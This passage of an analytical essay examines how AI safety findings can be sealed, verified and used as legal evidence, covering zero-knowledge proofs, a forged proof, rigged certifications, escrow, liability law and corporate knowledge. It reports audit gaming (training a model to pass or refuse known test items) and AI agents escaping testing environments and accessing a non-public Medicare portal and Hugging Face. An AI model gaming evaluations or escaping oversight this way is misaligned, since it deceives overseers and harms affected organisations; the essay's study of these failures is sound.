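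The team, from Google and three other institutions, had a better quantum circuit, meaning a sequence of operations for such a computer to carry out. Google's researchers had published circuits like this before, but now worried about helping attackers. They also worried that an unsupported claim could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. So they published a SHA-256 hash of each of two secret circuits, along with a zero-knowledge proof that a public checking program had accepted it. The program:

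1. hashes the secret circuit;
2. generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own bytes;
3. simulates the circuit on each input and stops if any answer is wrong;
4. counts the qubits and operations, and confirms that they are within the published limits.

Because the inputs depend on the circuit, the team couldn't choose easy ones. The attack tolerates a circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs. If a circuit were wrong more often than that, its chance of passing would be at most

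```
(1 − 0.01)^9,024 ≈ 2^−130
```

The chance has to be this small because a cheat could alter the circuit slightly, get a new set of inputs, and try again as often as its computing power allowed.

The proof covers only one step of the attack, the addition of two points on an elliptic curve. Readers have to work out the cost of the whole attack with ordinary arithmetic. For the faster circuit, each addition uses at most 2.1 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The attack needs 28 additions, each with some table lookups:

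```
28 × (2,100,000 + 3 × 2^16) ≈ 64 million
```

Babbush and colleagues give the total as at most 70 million. The nine-minute figure also depends on assumptions about machines that nobody has built, and the proof can't support those assumptions.

The hashes changed between two versions of the paper. The team first hashed each circuit as the program stored it in memory, then switched to hashing the file. They say the circuits are identical, but readers can't confirm that from the hashes. They could have avoided the doubt by choosing a canonical format before publishing.

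### A forged proof

On 17 April, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof that it had a better circuit than Google's. The proof passed Google's own verification and reported zero Toffoli gates, although the circuit used almost 6 million. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains how the company did it.

The company had found two mistakes in Google's checking program. The program didn't reject invalid operation codes, and certain invalid codes made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also let a circuit use the same qubit as both the input and the output of a gate. This allowed the circuit to erase information, which makes the calculation much easier but isn't possible with the real quantum gate.

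Google fixed the program and issued a new proof, and its scientific claims still stand. The proof system had correctly proved that the program accepted the circuit, but the program should have rejected it.

Proof systems can have mistakes too. According to *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, the security firm OtterSec announced in March that six systems from six organisations shared one error. Each left a value out of the hash that sets the random challenge, so a cheater could see the challenge before choosing the value to suit it. Most of the fixes took one or two lines of code.

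Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs shift the need for trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. The company could find Google's mistakes only because Google had published the checking program. An evaluator that wants people to believe its proof should publish its scoring program too, which is difficult if the program contains the hazardous answers.

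Google's proof will also become less reliable with age, because it rests on elliptic-curve cryptography. A quantum computer of the kind Google warns about could forge such proofs. Anyone relying on the proof in 2040 may need a timestamp showing that it was made before such computers existed.

### The secret lasted two months

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits that perform about as well as Google's, with around 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Craig Gidney, one of the Google authors, congratulated him the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) says that Schrottenloher worked out the key ideas from the Google team's earlier papers, and that the team hadn't expected the secret to last the year.

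Gidney now thinks they should have published openly, for three reasons. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and governments can also learn from the proof whom to threaten for the details.

These objections apply strongly to some AI safety findings. If a laboratory proved that it had a short prompt that defeats every model's safeguards, thousands of people would start looking for one. The objections apply less to the evaluator's result, because nobody can rebuild an unreleased model from a proof that it completed 37 hazardous tasks. But thieves would still learn from the proof that the model was worth stealing.

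### A valid certificate for a bad model

A certificate can mislead even when the proof is sound and the program that checks it is correct, because the laboratory saw the questions first. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* demonstrates this with an imaginary insurance company that uses a model to approve or deny claims. The company would prefer to deny nearly all claims, but an auditor requires the model to be accurate on a set of test claims.

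Once the company has the test claims, it builds a training set that contains each claim with the right answer, along with slightly altered copies that all have the answer "deny". A model trained on this data gets the test claims right and denies almost everything else. The company then commits to the model and proves, truthfully, that the model passed the test. It could even prove that it had trained the model correctly, because only the data is rigged.

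In experiments on six public datasets, models built in a similar way could score over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new examples of the same kind. The attack also made unfair models look fair. Adding extra copies of the audit data allowed the forged training data to pass standard statistical tests for differences between the two sets. Most of the experiments used decision trees, a simple kind of model, with some preliminary work on neural networks. These experiments don't show how well the method would work on a large language model, but a laboratory that knew the evaluator's 100 tasks could train its model to refuse those specifically.

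The researchers examined nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable. Several of the papers didn't specify whether the company must commit to its model before seeing the test data.

The remedy is for the laboratory to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test questions at random. The laboratory then proves the result on those questions. The auditor can't reuse questions once a laboratory has seen them. Running the test in an enclave helps because the laboratory never needs to see the questions.

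The auditor also needs enough questions. The paper allows a margin δ above the pass mark and bounds the chance of a wrong verdict, in either direction, by

```
2 × e^(−2nδ²)
```

where n is the number of questions. With 10,000 questions and a margin of 2 percentage points, the chance is below 0.1%. A model that passes is then almost certainly within 4 points of the mark. With only 100 tasks, the same confidence requires a margin of about 19.5 points. If the evaluator set its mark at 30%, a pass would rule out only true completion rates above 69%. This bound is cautious, and a more exact calculation would do better, but no cryptography can make 100 tasks as informative as 10,000.

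### Asking somebody to read it

The evaluator could show its report to a reviewer whom others trust. The reviewer checks the report against its hash, reads the transcripts, repeats some of the tasks on the model, and signs a statement that includes the hash. Anthropic did something similar when it paid outside security firms to check its model's findings, though not as a way of opening the hashes.

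A reviewer can notice problems that neither an enclave nor a proof would detect. They might see that the software counted refusals as successes, or that the "hazardous" tasks asked for information found in a school textbook. They can also ask the evaluator why it chose those tasks and whether it ran any others.

But the public can't check the reviewer's work. The reviewer may be careless or depend on the laboratory for future contracts, and is one more person who could leak the report. The reviewer also can't detect a well-made fake just by reading the report, so they need access to the model and need to know that it is the same one the evaluator tested.

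The value of a reviewer's statement depends on its details. Readers learn very little from "I found the report credible." They learn much more if the reviewer says that they chose 20 tasks at random, ran them on a model with a given hash, and got the reported outcome in 18. The reviewer should also disclose who chose and paid them, and what they asked for but didn't get.

For most safety findings, this is probably the best current method, because a finding usually includes a judgement about danger that no program can make. An enclave could help the reviewer by establishing which model produced the transcripts. Two or three reviewers working separately would be more convincing than one, though each adds to the risk of a leak.

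### Opening the model later

All of these methods ask outsiders to accept something they can't test for themselves. A proposal from August 2026 would let them test it eventually, by putting the model itself in escrow. It has three parts:

1. The laboratory adds a hash to the name of every version it deploys. At present, customers who use "Model 4.5" on two different days can't tell whether they used the same model.
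2. The laboratory runs its published safety tests inside an enclave, which records the complete transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
3. The laboratory places an exact copy of the deployed model in escrow, to be opened on a schedule fixed in advance. The copy might open, for example, once publicly available models are ahead of it on every risk that the laboratory tracks.

Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the model in escrow had produced particular answers.

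If the escrow opens in 2029, anyone could hash the model and compare the hash with the record from 3 March 2026. They could also rerun the 100 tasks if the evaluator released those too. By then the model should add little danger, because people could already download something more capable.

An exact replay would require the laboratory to fix how the computers round numbers. Solberg used whole numbers because of the same difficulty. Without an exact replay, outsiders could still repeat the test several times and see whether scores near 37 were typical. The escrow would also have to include any hidden instructions and safety filters, because the weights alone can behave very differently from the product customers used.

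Thieves would have far more reason to steal a stored copy of a leading model than a sealed report. The laboratory could encrypt the copy and split the key among several custodians, as the evaluator could with its report.

An independent party also needs to judge whether the condition for opening has been met. If the laboratory decides for itself whether public models have overtaken its own on every risk, it can keep the result sealed by repeatedly finding another risk on which they haven't.

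## Can a dated record prove who knew of a risk?

In 2028 somebody uses the laboratory's model to cause serious harm, and the victims sue. Their lawyers obtain the evaluator's report and match it to the hash from 3 March 2026, and an expert confirms that the model completed 37 of the 100 tasks. The lawyers want to show that the laboratory knew of the danger in March. The laboratory answers that it first heard of the result in June, after it had released the model. The hash can't settle this because it doesn't show what happened to the report after the evaluator wrote it.

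### From a file to a company's knowledge

The lawyers have to establish six things:

| What they must show | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| The report existed by 3 March | the report, the salt and an outside timestamp |
| The laboratory had a copy | mail-server records, a signed receipt, a hash that the laboratory itself published |
| A particular manager read it | file-access records, a reply, meeting minutes, testimony |
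| The manager understood the risk | the wording of the reply, the manager's training, what the manager did next |
| The finding was credible at the time | the test's methods, repeat runs, what other experts thought then |
| The manager's knowledge counts as the laboratory's | the manager's job and the applicable law |

The evaluator's mail server can show that it sent the report at 16:10 on 3 March, and the laboratory's server can show that the message arrived. Each organisation controls its own server, so two matching records are much stronger evidence than one.

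Reading is harder to prove than delivery. An access log might show that the manager's account had the file open for 40 seconds on 20 March. It wouldn't show whether the manager or an assistant was at the keyboard, or whether anyone reached the results on page 14. A two-line reply would be far better evidence. If the manager wrote back that 37 was much worse than expected and asked to hold the report until after the launch, the lawyers could use that email to prove delivery, reading and understanding.

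Without such a reply, we can only infer whether a manager understood the result. A score of 37 out of 100 means little to somebody who doesn't know how hard the tasks are, and the manager might honestly have taken them for textbook questions. Later conduct can help, because a manager who postponed a launch or called a lawyer the next morning probably understood the result.

The court has to judge the report's credibility by what people could tell in March 2026, which is difficult once it knows what happened in 2028. The manager may have received 200 alarming reports that spring, of which 199 came to nothing. If the victims' lawyers produce only the one that came true, they are doing something close to the selective opening described earlier, even if they don't realise it. The court needs to see the other 199, or at least know how many there were.

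The hash contributes little, as a rough calculation shows. If each of the six steps is 90% likely once the earlier ones hold, the whole chain is about 53% likely. A perfect timestamp raises the first step to 100% and the chain to about 59%. Courts don't usually multiply probabilities this way, since a jury considers each element of a claim separately, but anyone trying to work out what happened should.

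### When there is no record

If the laboratory has no record of the report before June, that is weak evidence that nobody there knew about the risk. The evaluator might have telephoned. The manager might have read the report on somebody else's screen, asked staff not to put such things in writing, or deleted the email.

A missing record can sometimes be good evidence. US Federal Rule of Evidence 803(7), reproduced in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, lets a party use a missing entry to prove that something didn't happen, if the organisation regularly kept records of that kind and the other side doesn't show the source to be untrustworthy. A hospital that logs every dose can use the rule to show that a nurse gave none. If a laboratory hashes reports only when it chooses to, a missing hash is weak evidence that no report existed. It would be stronger evidence if the laboratory stamped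 all its documents every evening, as Haber and Stornetta suggested, but it still wouldn't show whether someone had heard about the risk by phone.

The same limitation applies to any record that a company offers in its own defence. A timestamp from June is useful for proving that the laboratory knew by June, but almost useless for proving that it didn't know earlier, because the manager could have known for months before writing anything down.

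### Getting the record into court

In US federal courts, a party who wants to use a document must first authenticate it. Rule 901(a), as given in CounselStack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, requires enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. This bar is low because the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could accept the document as genuine. The jury can still reject it.

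Authentication used to require a live witness even when nobody seriously doubted the record. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives the example of Chelsea Manning's court-martial in 2013. Prosecutors had a copy of a WikiLeaks page from the Internet Archive, and the judge would admit it only if they brought somebody from San Francisco to Maryland to vouch for it. Two rules that took effect in December 2017 let a written certificate from a qualified person replace that witness, provided the other side gets notice and a chance to object:

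- **Rule 902(13)** covers records generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result. A token from a timestamp authority seems to fit, and so might an entry in a transparency log.
- **Rule 902(14)** covers data copied from a device or file, if a process of digital identification shows that the copy is true. In practice this usually means comparing hashes.

The claim that US courts accept hashes often refers to Rule 902(14), which is about showing that a copy matches its original, not about dates. For example, a technician copies a suspect's phone, hashes the original and the copy, and certifies that they match. For the evaluator's report, such a certificate would show that the lawyers' copy is identical to the file on the evaluator's disk. The timestamp has to establish the date, and it needs its own certificate or witness.

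A certificate also doesn't make everything in the document admissible, because the rule against hearsay generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. The 2016 article contrasts two documents from a drugs case. A laboratory machine's printout showing heroin is not hearsay, because hearsay requires a statement by a person. A chemist's affidavit stating the opinion that the sample contained heroin is hearsay, so the chemist has to testify. By the same reasoning, a certificate could be enough to admit an automatic log of the evaluator's 100 runs, but not the researcher's conclusion that the model was too dangerous to release.

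A dated record could also leave its author in doubt. In *United States v. Browne*, decided in 2016, prosecutors had Facebook chats from an account named "Billy Button". Facebook's records could show which accounts exchanged messages and when. To show that the defendant was Billy Button, the prosecutors relied on his own admission to the police, on victims who had met him, and on a phone found at his home. A digital signature on a hash raises the same difficulty because it identifies a key, which somebody still has to connect to a person.

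The hearsay rule is less of an obstacle for the victims' lawyers than this may suggest. It doesn't apply if they offer the report only to show that the manager had received a warning, and not to prove that the warning was true. If the laboratory's employees wrote a document as part of their jobs, the lawyers can use it against the laboratory under a separate rule for an opposing party's statements.

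The laboratory has no such shortcut when it wants to use its own sealed report to show that it acted carefully. It would probably rely on the business-records exception, Rule 803(6), set out in OpenCasebook's *803(6) and 902(10)*. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. The exception does not apply if the other side shows that the circumstances make the record untrustworthy.

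A timestamp helps show that a record was made "at or near the time". The requirement of regular practice is harder to meet for a laboratory that seals only the reports it expects to be disputed. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway tried to use a statement its engineer had given after a crossing accident. The US Supreme Court excluded it, reasoning that such statements were mainly useful for litigation, not for running trains. A laboratory that routinely seals every evaluation would have a stronger argument that it meets the requirement.

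AI is putting some pressure on these rules because convincing fakes are now easy to make. According to the 2016 article, speculation that electronic evidence might have been tampered with isn't enough to exclude it. U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) contains a possible Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. Once an opponent had given enough reason to suspect a deepfake, the party offering the item would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. A timestamp from March 2026 would be good evidence that nobody generated the report in 2028 for the trial, but it wouldn't rule out that somebody faked it in March 2026.

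A separate proposal, Rule 707, would have covered AI output that amounts to an expert opinion, such as an evaluation report that a model wrote by itself. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the advisory committee decided in May not to advance it, and the earliest any version could take effect is more than three years away.

### What EU law presumes

EU law gives some timestamps an advantage as evidence. Under Article 41 of the eIDAS Regulation, which governs electronic signatures and similar services, courts may not reject a timestamp solely because it is electronic or because it isn't "qualified". A qualified timestamp must come from a provider that a national authority supervises and lists publicly, and must meet further technical requirements. In 2025 the European Commission adopted detailed rules on accurate time sources and on how providers bind the time to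 the data.

The court presumes that a qualified timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data bound to them are intact. Anyone who disputes either presumption has to produce evidence against it. If the evaluator sent the provider only a hash, the data are the hash, and the evaluator still has to show that its report produces that hash.

The presumption doesn't cover who wrote the report, whether it was true, whether it already existed in January, or whether anyone read it. OpenTimestamps isn't a qualified provider, so the evaluator would have to explain to a European judge how a Bitcoin proof works, probably through an expert. Vermont gives blockchain records a similar presumption about when they were recorded, and its statute explicitly excludes the truth of their contents.

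### Actual knowledge, and knowledge the law supplies

What the victims must prove about the manager's knowledge depends on the kind of claim they bring. A fraud claim generally requires that somebody knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A negligence claim needs only constructive knowledge, meaning that the laboratory should have known of the risk. Courts routinely infer actual knowledge from circumstances, since few defendants admit to it.

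Constructive knowledge can include whatever an expert in the field would know. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about an insulation worker made ill by asbestos, a US appeals court held manufacturers to that standard and said they had to keep up with research and test their own products. Under that standard, the laboratory might lose even if the evaluator's email had gone to a spam folder, because a competent developer would have run a similar test before release. The sealed report would then serve mainly as proof that the test was possible in March.

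Wilful blindness falls between carelessness and knowledge, but US courts treat it as equivalent to actual knowledge. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The defendant in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying.

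A manager who sees the subject line "37 of 100 hazardous tasks completed" and orders staff not to open the attachment would probably meet both requirements, but a manager who merely has 4,000 unread messages would not. A sealed deposit could also become evidence against a laboratory that strongly suspected a bad result and asked the evaluator to lock the report away unread, because the custodian's receipt would record when the laboratory chose not to read it.

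US law generally treats a company as knowing what an employee knows if the matter falls within that employee's job, so what the head of safety testing knows normally counts even if the board never hears of it. If a cook overhears the score in the canteen, the company normally isn't treated as knowing it. The evaluator's knowledge on 3 March doesn't automatically count as the laboratory's either, although the victims might argue that it does if the laboratory had hired the evaluator to test the model on its behalf.

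Courts disagree about whether a company knows everything its employees know between them. The best-known case supporting that view is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). The bank had failed to report 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, which a customer made by handing a teller several cheques, each for less than that amount. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The appeals court upheld the conviction, although there was also evidence that particular employees knew enough by themselves.

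In 2010, in *United States v. Science Applications International*, another appeals court refused to apply this reasoning to false claims for government money. It held that combining pieces of information that employees held innocently would punish a company for something closer to constructive knowledge than the statute allowed. That seems the better view when a company is accused of dishonesty, because a company has not lied if each employee knew only a harmless fragment. It is less persuasive when a company is accused of failing to put the fragments together.

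Knowledge of a risk could easily be split among people in a laboratory. One researcher might know that the model completed 37 tasks, a biologist that the tasks are realistic, and an engineer that the released safeguards are easy to remove. Timestamped notes would prove that each of them knew their part by a certain date, but not that anyone ever put the three facts together.

It is even less clear whether a company knows what only its software has detected. In a 2020 dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades, *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the program. The program followed fixed rules, so the decision is a poor guide to AI agents that detect things their programmers never thought of.

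### The EU defence of undiscoverable defects

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer knew of the risk. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

What anyone knew becomes relevant again under the development-risk defence. The manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. The relevant period runs from the product's release for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, and control can include supplying updates. A finding made after release can therefore still defeat the defence. Member states may withhold the defence in some circumstances.

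An earlier directive contained a similar defence, which the Court of Justice interpreted in 1997 in case C-300/95, *Commission v United Kingdom*. The Court held that the test is objective and includes the most advanced knowledge in existence, regardless of what the particular manufacturer knew or what is usual in its industry. But the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

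Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the Court, illustrated accessibility with the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a study in Chinese in a local journal that never leaves the region. It would be unrealistic to expect a European manufacturer to know of that study, but the manufacturer should know of one published in English in an international journal. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a case about blood infected with hepatitis C, the English High Court suggested that unpublished research kept inside one company's laboratory would also be inaccessible.

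A sealed finding would not itself defeat the defence of a rival developer whose model has the same flaw. The rival could see the evaluator's hash on the internet but could not read the finding, so the finding was not accessible to it.

A rival developer's defence depends on whether the defect could be discovered, so the method the evaluator used to find it might matter even though the result was secret. If the evaluator used ordinary techniques that any developer could have used, its report is good evidence that the state of knowledge allowed discovery. If the evaluator relied on a new technique that it also sealed, the rival has a much better case.

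A laboratory that received the report before release, or sealed the finding itself, should not be able to claim that the defect was undiscoverable. The manufacturer has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, and it can hardly do so if it had already made the discovery or been told of it. The knowledge was also accessible to the party that most needed it. A literal reading of the 1997 judgment might still help the laboratory, because the test disregards what the manufacturer actually knew and a secret finding isn't accessible to the scientific world. On that reading, a company could use the defence by hiding its discovery well enough. No court has yet decided the point under the new directive, but a laboratory would be unwise to rely on the literal reading.

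If the timestamp shows that the laboratory held the finding before it released the model, the defence will probably fail at the outset. Without a reliable date on the report, the two sides will argue over whether it came before or after the release.

### What Exxon's own papers showed

For decades, historians and lawyers have used ordinary documents, without cryptography, to prove what companies knew. For example, *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compares observed temperatures with the earlier projections that the oil company's scientists reported in internal documents and academic papers between 1977 and 2003.

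Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the measure. On average, they projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched the projections of independent academic and government scientists over the same period.

The second comparison matters more for deciding whether the company knew of the risk. A forecast can come true by luck, and managers may have had good reason to ignore it at the time. Agreement with independent scientists shows that the company's projections were credible when its scientists made them.

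The documents also link the science to particular readers and dates, which a hash alone does not do. In 1977 the Exxon scientist James Black briefed the company's senior management committee on the greenhouse effect. In November 1982 a manager circulated a long briefing on the subject, with a covering letter saying that the material had already gone widely to Exxon's management and that staff should not distribute it outside the company.

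Even this record hasn't settled what ExxonMobil is liable for, because proving what a company knew doesn't by itself prove that it broke a particular law. ExxonMobil rejects the accusation that it knew and hid the truth, and points out that its scientists published much of their work. In 2019 New York's attorney general lost a securities fraud case against the company. The case concerned what it had told investors about the costs of future climate rules, and the judge said he wasn't absolving it of responsibility for climate change.

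### Lawsuits that allege earlier warnings

Several current lawsuits against AI companies depend on what the companies knew. The accounts below are all allegations, and the evidence for them varies.

Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, comes closest to the Exxon pattern. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the suit quotes an email in which Jan Leike, then head of a team working on long-term safety, complained to the board that the company put products and revenue ahead of safety. An email has an author, named recipients and a date, so it would be good evidence that the directors received a warning. But the quoted passage is about priorities and identifies no specific danger to users. Florida also alleges that OpenAI cut months of testing of its GPT-4o model to a week and that Altman personally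 overruled safety staff who wanted longer. If so, there may be messages from that time showing what worried the staff.

Other suits repeat the claim about shortened testing. Stranch, Jennings & Garvey (2026), a law firm suing OpenAI on behalf of a user who suffered a psychotic episode, announced that its investigation had found warnings from OpenAI's safety teams. The announcement doesn't identify a document, author or date. In October, eight US states sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so the eight suits shouldn't be counted as independent sources.

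Two of the private suits show the difference between storing information and knowing it. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports a Canadian mother's claim that her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times over 18 months before she died, and that OpenAI never alerted anyone. OpenAI's computers processed each message, but unless a system flagged one for review, it is possible that no employee saw any of them. The family mainly argues that somebody should have seen them.

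In the other, a woman says that her former partner used ChatGPT to help him harass her. Divya (2026) reports in *ChatGPT ignored warnings?* that OpenAI's system allegedly flagged the man's account for high-risk activity, and that the company suspended the account, then restored it after a review. The woman also wrote to OpenAI, which acknowledged her complaint. If a person carried out the review, these records would be strong evidence of actual knowledge. They would show that somebody examined the account and made a decision about it, and that the company later received a specific warning from the person at risk.

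On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped from their testing environment. Only "ignored" implies that someone at OpenAI noticed the signs. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that a party believes something but can't yet vouch for it directly. It also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

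OpenAI claims that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That might help against an accusation of knowing misconduct, but California treats it as evidence of poor monitoring. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several nonprofits filed against five AI companies four days before California filed its own complaint, also stresses that OpenAI took days to discover the attack. A company whose agents can do damage within hours may find its ignorance of an attack as hard to defend as knowledge of it.

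OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the state's claims. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major laboratory faces the same challenge and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports. For proving prior knowledge, the dates of the incidents matter more than their number. An incident would have been a warning about July if OpenAI's staff had noticed it by June, but not if they found it in a later search.

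### The Medicare portal

The best-documented AI case so far about who knew what, and when, comes from Australia. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an agent internally and asked it to research public spending on medicine. The agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and read files that weren't public. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and texts, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) compiled a timeline. In Australian Eastern Standard Time, the main events were:

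| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a security flaw |
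| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and several security bodies have heard |

(Many reports give 18 June and 11 August, which were the dates in California. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) counts 84 days from the breach to the email, but that combines a Californian date with an Australian one. In either time zone it was 83.)

For the first eight weeks, OpenAI had the evidence but apparently didn't know about it. Its security team found the incident during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so a record of what the agent did must have been on OpenAI's systems all along. If the company had timestamped its agents' logs while the agents ran, as Brömme proposes, it could now prove that this record existed in June, but not that anybody had read it. It is fair to ask whether OpenAI should have known by then, since the review shows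 that it was able to search the logs.

Some of OpenAI's security staff knew about the breach by 12 August at the latest. Investigating such incidents was their job, so under the usual rule their knowledge would count as the company's, but that doesn't show that Altman himself knew. He met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and didn't mention the breach, as Mynavi News reported in *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). He may have chosen not to mention it, but it is equally possible that nobody had told him. A hash of the security team's notes wouldn't show whether he knew, but an August email telling him about the breach would.

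OpenAI attributed the month between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This implies that it did not think it knew enough yet to warn anybody. The argument has some merit, because a log entry in a review of billions of runs may well be a false alarm. But OpenAI has since abandoned that argument. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported.

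Services Australia then had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. OpenAI's warning reached it on 10 September, but nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The email described a "security vulnerability", like the tip-offs that researchers send to that mailbox, and staff handled it as one. They found the email on 11 September and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news took several more days to reach the prime minister's office. The Australian government could be said to have known on any of those three dates, or on the day the prime minister's office heard.

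OpenAI admits the breach, its discovery in August and the late warning, and the agency's emails establish the times in September. But the August date rests on OpenAI's account, and an engineer might have spotted the intrusion in July and said nothing.

No court or regulator has found that OpenAI broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent accessed the data without breaking any current law, and that the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government now plans to consider making it a crime to fail to prevent AI models from doing serious harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was loaded. Depending on how parliament drafts the offence, prosecutors might not have to prove that anyone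 at the company knew of the risk.

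## Will companies keep records that can be used against them?

The better a record proves what a laboratory knew, the more reason the laboratory has not to make it. California is suing OpenAI partly over agents that escaped its control. OpenAI itself told the state about more than 80 losses of control in testing, and a company that had never looked for such cases would have had none to report.

A laboratory that seals its findings voluntarily can leave a bad result unsealed, or seal it and never open it. Other industries used that kind of freedom to mislead the public for years. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, cites Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the tobacco industry's selective funding of research. It also cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about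 its painkiller Vioxx for five years. AI companies can mislead readers without hiding any study, for example by publishing only the scores of a model with its safeguards switched on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody gets around them.

### Is it safer not to test?

Companies sometimes argue that if test results can be used against them in court, they will run fewer tests. A rough calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous flaw, and that releasing a flawed model would lead to $1 billion in claims. If it never tested the model, it expects to lose half the time, because the victims have to argue that it should have known. If they find a report proving that it did know, it expects to lose 90% of the time. The test costs $5 million. The average cost of each choice then depends on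 how expensive the flaw is to fix:

| | The fix costs $50 million | The fix costs $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $50 million | $50 million |
| Test, and fix any flaw | $10 million | $65 million |
| Test, and release the model anyway | $95 million | $95 million |

The figures are invented, but they show that liability doesn't discourage all testing. The laboratory saves money by testing for flaws that are cheap to fix, but it does better not to look for flaws whose fix would mean scrapping the model or losing months to a competitor, and these may well be the most serious ones.

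Courts could change this by treating a failure to test as severely as ignoring a result. Not testing would then cost $90 million on average, and testing and fixing would be the cheapest choice in both columns. Liability for wilful blindness only partly does this, because it applies only when a company believes the fact is highly probable, and this laboratory puts the chance at 10%. A manufacturer's ordinary duty to test its products covers more cases.

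A dated record can also help a company that acted well. If the laboratory received the report on 3 March, postponed its launch on 5 March and confirmed a fix on 20 March, timestamps from those days would show that it didn't invent the paperwork after the accident. But the laboratory has to make the first record before it knows whether the fix will work, and if the fix fails, that record proves it knew of the danger.

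Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 407, victims can't use a safety measure that a company took after an accident to prove that the company was at fault. Most courts don't extend this protection to the investigation that led to the measure, so the company's written findings about the cause may still be used against it.

### Moving findings under legal privilege

A laboratory that might otherwise avoid tests can ask its lawyers to commission them. United States law protects material prepared for a lawsuit as well as legal advice, so the laboratory may later refuse to hand over the report if its lawyers hired the evaluator.

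Having lawyers direct an investigation doesn't always protect its report from disclosure. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, although lawyers had directed the work, because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons. Lawyers have adapted to such rulings. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), which draws on interviews with people who handle data breaches, found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a report. AI companies that followed the same advice would have no report to hash.

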